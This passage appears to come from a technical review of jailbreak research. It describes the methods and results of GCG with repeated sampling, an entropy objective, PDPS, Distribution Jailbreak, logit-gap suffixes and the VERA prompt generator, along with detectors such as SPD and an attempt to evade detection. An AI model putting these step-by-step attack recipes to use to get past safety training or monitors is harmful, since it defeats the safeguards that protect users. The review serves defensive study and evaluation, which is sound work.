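Sampling 50 replies takes about half as much compute as one GCG step, and a full run of 250 steps takes as much as 23,000 replies. At equal compute, sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It also let the attacker stop the search much earlier, which reduced the compute needed for the same success rate by a factor of up to about 100. For example, two GCG steps followed by 100 replies used about an eightieth of the standard attack's compute.

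Matching the harm of a standard attack took the least compute with 100 to 200 samples. For greater harm, the best number was usually close to 500, the most the researchers tried, so the true optimum may be higher. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) instead recommends moderate numbers for auditing a model, because it found that much of the rise in detected failures came early and that larger samples mainly added compute.

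The savings in practice may be smaller than the FLOP counts suggest. Models generate text one token at a time, which uses a graphics processor inefficiently unless the attacker generates many replies in parallel. The budget also excludes the computation needed to judge each reply. With a judge based on Gemma 2B, judging a reply from Gemma 3 1B could take more computation than generating it. The researchers found the best division of the budget after seeing the results, while an attacker would have to choose it in advance. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 70B with BEAST and PAIR, extra sampling also gave large improvements.

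The gain from sampling at temperature 0.7 comes from having more replies to choose from, not from individual replies being more harmful. Across all the experiments, 14.1% of single sampled replies succeeded, compared with 16.4% of greedy ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

To see how much of the gain came from judge errors, two people checked 400 replies that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. They agreed with 59% of the marks on greedy replies, and with 54% on sampled replies when no other reply to the same prompt was marked. After correcting for these errors, Beyer and colleagues put GCG's success on Llama 3.1 8B at 25% with one sample and 62% with 50. The 25% figure implies that nearly 80% of the marks were right. Using the 59% agreement rate instead would lower it to 19% and widen the gap between one sample and 50. The figure for 50 samples is less certain, because a judge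 that misreads one reply to a request may also misread similar replies.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. GCG succeeded less often on Gemma 3 1B than on Llama 3.1 8B with one sample (25% vs. 32%), but more often with 50 (73% vs. 65%). Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but very harmful replies. Each gap is seven or eight requests out of 100, so chance may partly explain the reversal. The order did not reverse under BEAST or PAIR.

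### Fewer refusals, not worse answers

To find out why search added so little for the compute it used, Beyer and colleagues tracked the distribution of harm scores during each attack. The scores tended to fall into three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant replies at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful replies above 0.5. These groups remained throughout a GCG attack.

Since a harmful reply is never a refusal, its probability splits into two factors:

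P(harmful|x) = P(no refusal|x) × P(harmful|no refusal, x).

If a search raises the first factor from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.4, the chance of a harmful reply rises from 0.04 to 0.20. GCG mainly raised the first factor, while the second stayed almost constant on every model except the deeply aligned Llama 2.

A fixed affirmative target could explain this pattern, but REINFORCE-GCG produced almost the same curves. The researchers first suspected a mismatch between the HarmBench judge that guided this attack and the StrongREJECT judge that measured it. They reran the attack with StrongREJECT in both roles and got similar results. Because StrongREJECT gives graded scores, the second run also makes it less likely that the HarmBench judge's nearly binary scores were the cause. Beyer and colleagues say the reason remains unclear. One untested possibility is that REINFORCE-GCG still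 favors compliant openings, because it starts from an affirmative seed and weights early tokens most heavily.

Some searches barely improved their prompts. The researchers drew 50 replies to the prompt from each step and compared its success rate with that of the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on the first prompt. AutoDAN had little room to improve on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B because its handwritten starting prompts already worked well on those models. For attacks that collect a reply at every step, part of the reported success may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than better prompts.

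### An entropy objective for the first token

If an attacker is going to sample many replies, the most likely one doesn't have to be harmful. Beyer and colleagues therefore tried an objective that makes the model's replies more varied. It uses the entropy of the first token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible choices:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i among a set of allowed tokens. The set leaves out control tokens, such as the one that ends a reply. GCG then minimizes −H instead of the loss on a fixed target.

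The derivative of H with respect to pᵢ is −(log pᵢ + 1). Moving a small amount of probability ε from token i to token j therefore changes the entropy by about

ε(log pᵢ + 1) − ε(log pⱼ + 1) = ε log(pᵢ/pⱼ).

The change is positive when token i is more probable than token j, and it is largest when i is the most probable token and j is the least probable. For a harmful request, the most probable first token usually begins a refusal. Maximizing entropy lowers that token's probability, even though the objective includes no refusal list, target text or judge.

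Suppose a refusal token has probability 0.97 and three other tokens have 0.01 each, and only one of those three leads to a harmful reply. The entropy is 0.17 nats. If the search lowers the refusal token's probability to 0.70 and raises the others to 0.10 each, the entropy rises to 0.94 nats and the chance of a harmful reply rises from 0.01 to 0.10. Greedy decoding still gives a refusal, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 samples rises from about 39% to 99%.

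Entropy is highest when all the allowed tokens are equally likely, and most of them would make poor openings. The method limits this problem by changing the objective for only the first token, so the model can continue normally from whatever token it draws. Extending the objective to later tokens did not help and sometimes made replies incoherent.

The table compares the two objectives with GCG. Each cell gives the success rate with the fixed target, then with the entropy objective.

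| Model | 5 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 1 sample | 250 steps, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% / 56% | 20% / 6% | 87% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% / 64% | 37% / 29% | 79% / 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7% / 3% | 2% / 1% | 11% / 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, deep alignment | 4% / 5% | 4% / 1% | 52% / 55% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy objective did worse than the fixed target with one sample and slightly better with 50, though a five-point difference on 100 requests is weak evidence. Its advantage after five steps is clearer. The fixed target's 79% is higher than GCG's 65% in the earlier table, probably because the comparison between models used matched compute.

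Sampling the plain request 50 times, with no search, succeeded on 46% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B. With 1,000 samples, the success rate was 65% according to the main text, while the appendix gives 61% at temperature 0.7 and 71% at temperature 1. Five steps with the entropy objective followed by 50 samples reached about the same level, using roughly as much compute as generating 510 replies. Raising the temperature above 1 could not replace search, because replies soon became incoherent.

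The entropy attack's harmful replies also sounded more like the model's usual answers. For one request about a romance scam, HarmBench's preset opening mistakenly named a technical support scam, so the fixed-target attack produced a script for the wrong scam. The entropy attack avoided this mistake because it has no preset opening.

Against circuit breakers, the objective reached a success rate of only 7% with 50 samples, and the fixed target did only slightly better, at 11%. A wider choice of first tokens would probably not help much against a defense that also acts later in the reply. Hughes and colleagues reported 52% on the same defended model, but they used up to 10,000 variations per request and a looser definition of success.

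### Deep alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow alignment. Llama 2 7B's chat model began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers prefilled its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

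The chat and base models' next-token probabilities along harmful answers differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less later. Prefilling more tokens from the start of a harmful answer raised the chat model's rate of harmful continuations from near zero to over 50%.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that learns from ratings of its own replies seldom produces a harmful opening once it has learned to refuse, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. Random sampling can still produce such an opening, which helps explain why repeated sampling works as an attack.

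To deepen the alignment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on example replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In Beyer and colleagues' tests of the resulting model, sampling alone, with 1,000 replies to each plain request, succeeded on only 9% of requests. But 250 steps of GCG followed by 50 samples succeeded on 52% with the fixed target and 55% with the entropy objective.

Beyer and colleagues suggest that the training examples covered only certain affirmative openings, while the entropy objective draws out others. But the fixed target uses a standard affirmative opening and did almost as well, so this can't be the whole explanation. On this model, unlike the others, GCG also made non-refusals more likely to be harmful. The search may therefore have weakened the model's recovery as well as its first refusal.

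A later proposal, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), looks for signs of harm during the reply. It inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and examines the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart from this state as they grew longer.

### Varying the replies instead of the prompt

Plain sampling wastes much of its budget on near-identical refusals. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, introduced Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which discards similar replies before the model has finished writing them. It searches over replies and does not optimize the prompt. To produce 16 replies, it works as follows:

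1. Generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 replies.
2. Keep a varied set of 256 and extend each by 64 tokens.
3. Keep 64 and extend each by 128 tokens.
4. Keep 16 and extend each by 256 tokens.

At each selection, PDPS looks for the set of partial replies that maximizes

average quality + λ × average distance between pairs.

Quality is the geometric mean of a reply's token probabilities, which favors fluent text. The distance between two replies is the angle between vectors that summarize their meaning, taken from the target model's last layer. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so PDPS adds one reply at a time, which guarantees at least half the best possible value. The experiments weight distance by λ = 64. Quality only ranges from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.016 in average distance outweighs any difference in quality, and the selection depends almost entirely on distance.

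Suppose PDPS must keep two of four partial replies. Three are refusals at a distance of 0.1 from each other, and the fourth, which isn't a refusal, is at a distance of 1.0 from each of them. PDPS picks the pair with the largest average distance, so it always keeps the fourth reply. A random choice would keep it half the time. PDPS uses no judge during this selection, so it can't exploit a judge's errors. However, it helps only if harmful replies differ in meaning from refusals. Hajra and colleagues found that they usually did, with some overlap.

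The tests covered four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 100 requests from each of four test sets. Averaged across models and test sets, at least one of 16 replies was harmful on 83% of requests with PDPS and 45% with plain sampling. With 64 replies, the rates were 96% and 70%. All methods added the same random suffix to the prompt, so the tests did not measure rates for unaltered requests.

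Comparing equal numbers of finished replies favors PDPS, because PDPS also generates many replies that it discards. It generates 94,208 tokens to produce 16 replies, enough for 184 complete replies of 512 tokens. The comparison still makes sense when people have to read every finished reply. In a comparison closer to equal compute, 64 replies from PDPS achieved at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 plain samples in 8% to 29% of the time. There is no comparison with about 200 plain samples, which would use a similar number of tokens.

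Hajra and colleagues also compared PDPS with prompt searches on Qwen2.5-7B, using AdvBench requests. GCG succeeded on 48% of the requests, PAIR on 29% and TAP on 26%. With 16 replies per request, plain sampling succeeded on 49% and PDPS on 71%. But GCG's 48% came from only one reply to its final prompt, and its success rate rose when the researchers sampled more replies.

The replies PDPS finds can also serve as training data. The researchers trained a model to prefer refusals over the harmful replies each method found, then tested it with 64 plain samples per request. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 24% after training on replies from PDPS, and to 36% after training on replies from plain sampling. They report no matching test on harmless requests, so the lower rate could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse everything.

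Searching over replies is less effective when nearly all of them are refusals. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, even 1,024 plain samples succeeded on just 56% of AdvBench requests. With 64 replies, PDPS succeeded on 43% and plain sampling on 15%. Adding the first words of the usual affirmative opening to the end of each request raised PDPS to 100% and plain sampling to 99%. A single greedy reply to the changed request succeeded 64% of the time, so sampling still helped, but PDPS had little advantage over plain sampling.

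## First-token probabilities in attack and detection

When a model refuses every version of a request, an attacker who reads only the text can't tell which prompts are promising. The token probabilities can still differ. Suppose two prompts both draw the reply "I can't help with that", but the first token "I" has a probability of 0.98 under the first prompt and 0.70 under the second. Greedy decoding produces the same refusal for both, although the second prompt is much closer to drawing a different reply. An attacker can use this difference to guide a search, and a defender can use similar differences to detect attacks.

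### What the first token reveals

Models refuse plain requests in very few ways, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) looked at the first token that three small chat models generated under greedy decoding in reply to 520 AdvBench requests. Depending on the model, that token was on a predefined list of refusal tokens for 92.1% to 98.8% of the requests.

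Fu and colleagues measured how similar the whole first-token distributions are. Their measure uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a reference Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), summed over all tokens i.

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and large when P gives substantial probability to tokens that are very rare under Q. For a set of N requests, Fu and colleagues average the distributions, compute their mean divergence from that average, and divide by log N to get a number J between 0 and 1. The similarity score is 1/(1 + J), so it runs from 0.5 to 1.

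On Llama 3 8B, the score was 0.975 for harmful requests and 0.566 for harmless ones. It was 0.914 and 0.538 on Phi-3.5 mini, and 0.741 and 0.521 on Qwen3 8B. Safety training may not explain the whole difference, because harmless requests ask for many kinds of text, so the responses would begin in different ways anyway. The Qwen3 result also shows that refusals are much less uniform on some models than on others.

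### Where the first token misleads

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, used the first token as a proxy for refusal and checked how often it fails. They collected pairs of prompts in which the model refused the original request but answered a jailbreak version of it, then compared the first words of the two replies. The words were the same in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) for Llama 3.1 8B and in 82 of 1,504 pairs (5.5%) for Gemma 2 2B. A few jailbreak methods accounted for many of these matches, so a tester can often predict where the proxy will fail.

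These figures cover only successful jailbreaks, so they don't show how often a jailbreak prompt changes the first word but the model still refuses. This could easily happen if the prompt demands a certain format.

Kumar and Ahuja describe two ways a harmful reply can begin like a refusal. In one case, the prompt asked for an ordinary answer followed by an unrestricted one, and the model refused in the first and complied in the second. In the other, the prompt asked for several numbered pieces of writing. The reply began with the Roman numeral "I", which matched the "I" of the original refusal, and the harmful content came later.

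The opposite error is also possible, as with Geisler and colleagues' Gemma suffix, which drew a compliant opening and then a harmless reply.

### Searching for prompts that depart from refusal

Fu and colleagues call their attack Distribution Jailbreak. It combines a ready-made jailbreak template with a suffix found by search:

1. Send the model many plain harmful requests and average the first-token distributions. This average is the reference Q.
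2. Insert a harmful request into each template in a pool, and rank the templates by the divergence of the resulting distribution from Q.
3. Run the full attack on a sample of requests with the highest-ranked templates, and choose the one that succeeds most often.
4. For each new request, add a random 30-token suffix to the chosen template. In each of ten rounds, make a batch of random changes to the suffix and adopt the version with the largest divergence from Q.

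Each trial of the search in step 4 requires only the first token's distribution, so the search can continue even if every full reply would be a refusal. It needs no gradient or judge, and it needs no attacker model because it does not reword the request or template.

The following example shows how the score separates the two prompts from the beginning of this section. It also includes a third prompt, which moves probability to a different refusal.

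| First token | Reference | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Divergence from reference | – | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For prompt B, the divergence is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.98) + 0.29 ln(0.29/0.01), or 0.74. The search therefore ranks B above A, although the model refuses both under greedy decoding. But prompt C gets the same score as B without making compliance any more likely, because the divergence measures how far a prompt shifts the first-token distribution from the usual refusal, not whether it shifts toward compliance. Testing the best templates on real requests in step 3 guards against this problem, but step 4 has no such check.

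Beyer and colleagues' entropy objective has the same limitation. Unlike entropy, the divergence can also be large when a single unusual token has nearly all the probability.

The attack can work with three levels of access. Open models supply the full distribution. For models that return only the 20 most likely tokens, Fu and colleagues assign a negligible probability, or floor, to the rest. The choice of floor affects the score. If a token has a probability of 0.3 under a new prompt but is missing from the reference, it adds 3.8 to the divergence with a floor of 10⁻⁶ and 6.5 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰. Templates reduce the problem because they narrow the range of openings. The number of different tokens that appeared in the top 20 across many requests fell from several hundred to under 100.

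For models that return no probabilities, the attack samples the first token ten times per prompt. Ten samples are enough to detect large differences in the probability of "I". If that probability is 0.98, all ten tokens will be "I" about 82% of the time, compared with only 3% at 0.70. Smaller differences are much harder to detect, since at 0.95 all ten will still be "I" 60% of the time.

### Results and what the score contributed

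The experiments covered AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. HarmBench's classifier judged one reply per request at temperature 0. The table gives success rates on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The four main baselines were TAP and three attacks that respectively mutate templates, hide requests in code and rewrite requests as harmless-looking tasks. Random search on the probability of "Sure" could not run on the Claude models.

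| Model | TAP | Best of the four main baselines | Random search | Distribution Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 52% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 68% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 80% | 12% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 72% | 32% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 40% | – | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34% | 83% | – | 91% |

Fu and colleagues discuss PAIR as another attack that lacks guidance when every reply is a refusal, but they ran only TAP, with a 7-billion-parameter attacker model. A stronger attacker might have done better. The results also don't show which attack uses the fewest queries, because the budgets are hard to compare. Searches could run for up to 20 iterations, with ten for the suffix search in Distribution Jailbreak, but each of those ten tests a whole batch of suffixes. Without log-probabilities, each suffix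 takes ten queries.

The comparison with random search gives the clearest evidence for the score. Random search and Distribution Jailbreak did about equally well on open models, where every token's probability is available. On GPT-4.1, "Sure" was often missing from the top 20 tokens, which left random search with nothing to optimize. The usual refusal tokens are much more likely to be in the top 20, so Distribution Jailbreak could still measure a move away from them.

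In the ablation, the template accounted for most of the attack's success. Across four models, the suffix alone succeeded on 0% to 15% of requests, the template alone on 60% to 91%, and the two together on 91% to 100%. Adding the suffix to the template raised success by 32 percentage points on Llama 3 8B, 17 on Claude 3 Haiku, 14 on GPT-4.1 and 9 on Phi-3.5 mini. Some of that gain might come from adding any random text. The ablation did not include a run with an unselected random suffix, which would have isolated the effect of the divergence score.

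### The refusal-affirmation logit gap

Li and Liu measure the direction that the divergence misses. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it into a probability. They compile one list of refusal tokens and one of affirmative tokens, and define the gap at the first position of the reply as

Δ = (highest logit on the refusal list) − (highest logit on the affirmative list).

At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "I" and "Unfortunately" are on the refusal list and "Sure" is on the affirmative list, the gap is ln(0.98/0.01), or 4.6, for prompt A in the table of toy probabilities, 0.9 for prompt B, and 4.2 for prompt C. Unlike the divergence, the gap shows that only B has moved much closer to compliance.

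To see how safety training changes the gap, Li and Liu compared chat models with their base models. The gap was higher in the chat model on 97.5% to 99.8% of the 520 AdvBench requests. The median gap rose from −3.8 to 1.5 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 0.8 to 12.7 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 2.4 to 14.8 on Gemma 2 2B. A gap of 12.7 means the leading refusal token is about 330,000 times as probable as the leading affirmative one.

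The gap's main prediction is that a suffix will work once it brings Δ to zero or below. If Δ₀ is the gap before the suffix and Δᵢ the gap after its i-th token, the reductions from k tokens add up to

(Δ₀ − Δ₁) + (Δ₁ − Δ₂) + … + (Δₖ₋₁ − Δₖ) = Δ₀ − Δₖ.

The gap therefore closes when the total reduction is at least Δ₀. Li and Liu's basic search takes tokens with fairly high probability under the model, estimates how much each would reduce the gap, and adds those with the largest estimated reductions until the estimates total more than Δ₀. It makes all the estimates before adding any token, although each added token changes the effect of the next. The correlation between estimated and actual reductions was 0.60 on Gemma, 0.42 on Llama and 0.11 on Qwen.

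Suffixes that left a smaller gap tended to succeed more often. Li and Liu call this a check of internal consistency because their search optimizes the gap, but they saw the same relation with random suffixes. Other results suggest the gap is only a rough predictor of success. Across 13 models, a single suffix from their search succeeded on about 31% of AdvBench requests, no better than a GCG suffix or random characters when an affirmative opening followed each. With eight suffixes per request, the success rates were 76.9% for their search, 64.7% for GCG and 54.4% for random characters. Li and Liu attribute this advantage to the variety of their suffixes, which tended to fail on different requests.

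The size of the gap also depends on the lists. Adding synonyms changed nothing, since the highest-scoring tokens were already on the lists. But cutting each list to three tokens lowered the average gap on Llama-3.2-1B from 12.7 to −0.3. The gap is therefore useful for comparing prompts or versions of one model with the same lists, but not for ranking different models by safety.

Li and Liu showed one such use by training two Qwen models to refuse prompts containing four of their suffixes. They then tested the models on four held-out suffixes and on new ones found by another search. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the held-out suffixes still succeeded on 63.8% of requests and the new ones on 56.2%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 1.5% and 0%. The training generalized on the larger model, while the smaller one mostly learned to resist the suffixes it had seen.

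### Detecting attacks in a single pass

Defenders can use the same probabilities to detect jailbreaks. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed that a model usually has one or two likely first tokens after a harmless prompt. It tends to have more after a successful jailbreak, which raises the entropy.

The SPD detector uses the first five positions of the reply. At each position, it takes the 50 most likely tokens and records −log p for each, where p is the token's probability, giving 250 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two classes from labeled examples, then labels the prompt as an attack or as harmless. Its radial basis function kernel measures the similarity of two prompts with feature vectors u and v as exp(−γ‖u − v‖²) and allows the boundary to curve.

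The "single pass" is one short generation, because the model has to generate four tokens before it can compute the probabilities for the fifth position. This took 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama 2, compared with almost 20 seconds for SmoothLLM, which generates replies to ten altered copies of the prompt. OpenAI's models returned only the top five tokens in these tests, so the detector read 25 positions instead.

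| Model | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0–0.25% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.7–12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

The ranges cover two sets of harmless prompts. The attacks had all succeeded before the test, and the GPT-4 figure comes from only 40 attacks. On Vicuna, the detector found 99% of GCG prompts but 79% of PAIR prompts.

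A false-positive rate of around 12% would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with Vicuna's rates flags about 118 harmless prompts for each attack it could catch, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The rate can also rise on unfamiliar prompts. Vicuna's detector flagged 67.6% of prompts from a set of coding tasks, but 8.6% after Candogan and colleagues added 200 such prompts to its training data. Llama 2's detector flagged only 0.2% of the coding prompts without the added training data.

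Detection also depends on which attacks the training data include. When Candogan and colleagues trained Vicuna's detector only on GCG prompts, it found 98% of other GCG prompts but only 5% of PAIR prompts and no AutoDAN prompts. A detector trained only on PAIR found 84% of prompts from another attack that uses a language model to write persuasive requests. Retraining takes seconds, but someone must first notice a new kind of attack and collect examples.

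### When the attacker knows about the detector

Candogan and colleagues also tested whether GCG could find jailbreaks that leave the output distribution looking normal. They added a penalty to its loss:

−log P(r|x) + λD,

where D is the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and its average for harmless prompts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On Llama 2, ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps. With the penalty, it never succeeded in 500 steps on any request they tried, with two random seeds. Both parts of the loss fell at first and then began to oscillate after about 200 steps in the example they show.

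Candogan and colleagues suggest that a harmful reply is inherently unnatural for the model, so forcing it to look natural may be impossible. Their results make this doubtful. Individual harmless prompts diverged from the average by 0.03 to 0.62, and ordinary GCG attacks had divergences of 0.2 to 0.5. By this measure, the unpenalized attacks already looked harmless, although the SVM could detect them. The penalty therefore made the search harder without necessarily helping the attacks evade the detector.

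A stronger test would penalize the SVM's own score, which an attacker with the weights of both models could differentiate. It would also drop the fixed target, because forcing one opening conflicts with matching the average opening of harmless replies. An attack that maximized expected harm could instead use whichever harmful reply the detector scored as most normal. Circuit breakers withstood their first tests but failed when the attack was changed, which is a reason for caution here.

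Li and Liu later tested other kinds of filter, and their results show how much detection can depend on the attack. A perplexity filter cut the success rate of eight GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but cut that of Li and Liu's own, more fluent suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%. Llama Guard 3, which checks the finished reply instead of the prompt, reduced the two rates to 8.5% and 17.5%. It blocked a similar share of replies for both kinds of suffix, probably because it classifies the harmful content itself.

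Fu and colleagues likewise found that filtering replies with Llama Guard reduced Distribution Jailbreak's success rate from 95% to 36% on Llama 3 8B and from 82% to 51% on GPT-4.1 nano. SmoothLLM reduced it only to 87% and 80%, respectively.

### Withholding token probabilities

A provider could respond to these attacks by no longer returning token probabilities. This would stop a direct random search on the probability of "Sure" and remove the signal that the logit gap search uses. That signal is already weak when an interface returns only 20 tokens. In Li and Liu's tests, scoring with only the top 20 gave the same best token as scoring with all the logits on at most 18% of requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, success fell from 42.5% with all the logits to 24.5% when the search could score and choose only among the top 20.

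Attackers could still estimate the first-token distribution by sampling. Distribution Jailbreak did this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and succeeded on 53% to 64% of requests, depending on the test set. Withholding probabilities multiplies the number of queries by ten in this case, which raises the cost and may make the attack easier to notice. A provider could prevent the estimate only by always returning the same reply to a given prompt, which most users would not want.

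Attacks that use only the text of replies, such as PAIR and TAP, would be unaffected. Suffixes that an attacker finds on an open model and transfers would also be unaffected, although their success varies widely. Li and Liu's suffixes, found without using Llama-3.3-70B's probabilities, succeeded on 26.3% of requests to that model, compared with 8.3% for an affirmative opening alone. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 5.4% and 4.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

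A provider that withholds probabilities from users can still use them in its own detector, but outside researchers would no longer be able to use them in theirs. Candogan and colleagues could test their detector on OpenAI's models only because the interface returned the five most likely tokens.

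## Prompt generators that learn a distribution of attacks

Withholding token probabilities does little to stop an attacker who samples whole prompts from a prompt generator. The generator needs only the target's replies, and some generators need nothing from the target until the attacker tests the finished prompts. A generator can also produce many different prompts for one request, whereas a search like GCG usually produces one.

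### Prompts given a reply

The output distribution P(y|x) gives the probability of each reply to a given prompt. A prompt generator aims for a distribution in the opposite direction, P(x|y), which gives the probability of each prompt when the reply is known. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y).

Here P(x) is the prior, which describes how plausible a prompt is before anyone sees a reply. P(y) is the sum of P(y|x) P(x) over all prompts and makes the result add up to 1. An attacker usually accepts any harmful reply to the request, so y can also stand for the whole set of harmful replies. Suppose there are only three prompts:

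| Prompt | Prior | Chance of a harmful reply | Product | Probability given a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.06 |
| Reworded request | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.60 |
| Role play | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 0.0149, so a prompt drawn from the prior gets a harmful reply about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 23% for a prompt drawn from the last column. A search that maximized expected harm would get harmful replies even more often because it would always choose the role play, but it would never show that the reworded request also works.

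An ordinary language model can compute P(y|x) for any prompt, but it can't directly sample from P(x|y), because it generates text from left to right and the prompt comes before the reply. To choose the prompt's first token with the correct probability, the attacker would have to take each possible token and sum the chance of reaching y over every way of finishing the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000¹⁹ ways to finish. The attacker could instead draw prompts from the prior and keep each one with probability P(y|x). In the example, this takes about 67 draws for every prompt kept. Against a model that refuses almost everything, it could take millions.

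### Training a generator on a judge's scores

*VERA*, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, trains a language model q(x) to approximate the distribution of prompts given a harmful reply. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the two,

D(q‖P) = E[log q(x) − log P(x|y\*)],

where y\* stands for any harmful reply to the request and the average is over prompts drawn from q. Bayes' rule splits log P(x|y\*) into log P(y\*|x) + log P(x) − log P(y\*). The last term doesn't depend on the generator, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing

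E[log P(y\*|x) + log P(x) − log q(x)].

The first term rewards prompts that tend to draw a harmful reply. The second rewards prompts that are plausible under the prior, which is the untrained generator. The third penalizes the generator for giving too much probability to any one prompt, which keeps the prompts varied. If q could take any form, the best q in the toy example would be the last column of the table. With the first term alone, the best q would put all its probability on the role play.

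Computing P(y\*|x) would require a list of every harmful reply and the target's probability for each, so VERA instead uses a judge's score between 0 and 1 for a single reply. Because the objective averages the logarithm of that score, it undervalues prompts that work only some of the time, as Maus and colleagues' classifier loss does. This may not matter much on an easy target such as Vicuna 7B, where the scores for ten replies to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of only 0.107.

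Writing f(x) for the expression inside the average, the gradient with respect to the generator's weights is

∇E[f(x)] = E[f(x) ∇log q(x)] ≈ (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) ∇log q(xᵢ),

for N prompts drawn from the generator. This is the REINFORCE identity that Geisler and colleagues used, but the gradient runs through the generator instead of the target model, so black-box access is enough. The weights also affect f(x) itself, through −log q(x), but that contribution averages to zero.

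The generator is Vicuna 7B with a small set of trainable weights added. At each step, it writes 32 prompts, the target answers each one, and the judge scores the answers. If any score passes a threshold, training stops and VERA returns that prompt. Otherwise, VERA updates the generator and continues for up to ten epochs. The researchers found that stopping early kept the generator from degenerating. However, if a request is easy, training may stop before the generator has learned much of a distribution.

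Two ablations show that training and variety both contribute to success. With the same number of prompts, the success rate was 48.5% with the generator frozen and 94.0% after training. The second ablation varied the weight on the two terms that keep the generator close to its prior. The success rate was 76.5% with a weight of zero, 94.0% with the standard weight of 0.8 and 87.5% with 1.2. In theory, a weight of 0.8 makes the best q proportional to P(x) × P(y\*|x)^1.25, which favors effective prompts slightly more than Bayes' rule does.

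The main experiment covered the 400 text behaviors in HarmBench. HarmBench's validation classifier guided the training, and its Llama 2 13B classifier measured success. The baseline figures come from the HarmBench leaderboard.

| Target | VERA | Best other attack without gradients | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.8% | 9.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 70.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
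| Baichuan 2 7B | 64.8% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 46.0% |
| R2D2 | 63.5% | 60.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.3% | 47.5% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 48.5% | 38.8% | – |

R2D2 is a version of Zephyr 7B trained to resist GCG, which explains GCG's low score on it. VERA averaged 50.5% over the eight models, about ten percentage points more than TAP. (The paper's conclusion gives a maximum of 78.6%, but the highest figure in its results table is 72.0%.) VERA's lead over the best alternative on any one model was often small, and GCG did much better than VERA on Llama 2 7B.

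Against Llama 2, VERA shows a weakness it shares with other methods that sample replies. If all 32 prompts draw refusals, their scores barely differ and give the generator no direction. The other two terms then pull it back towards its starting point. The researchers acknowledge this problem and also note that each request needs its own training run. Training therefore saves effort only for someone who wants many prompts for the same request.

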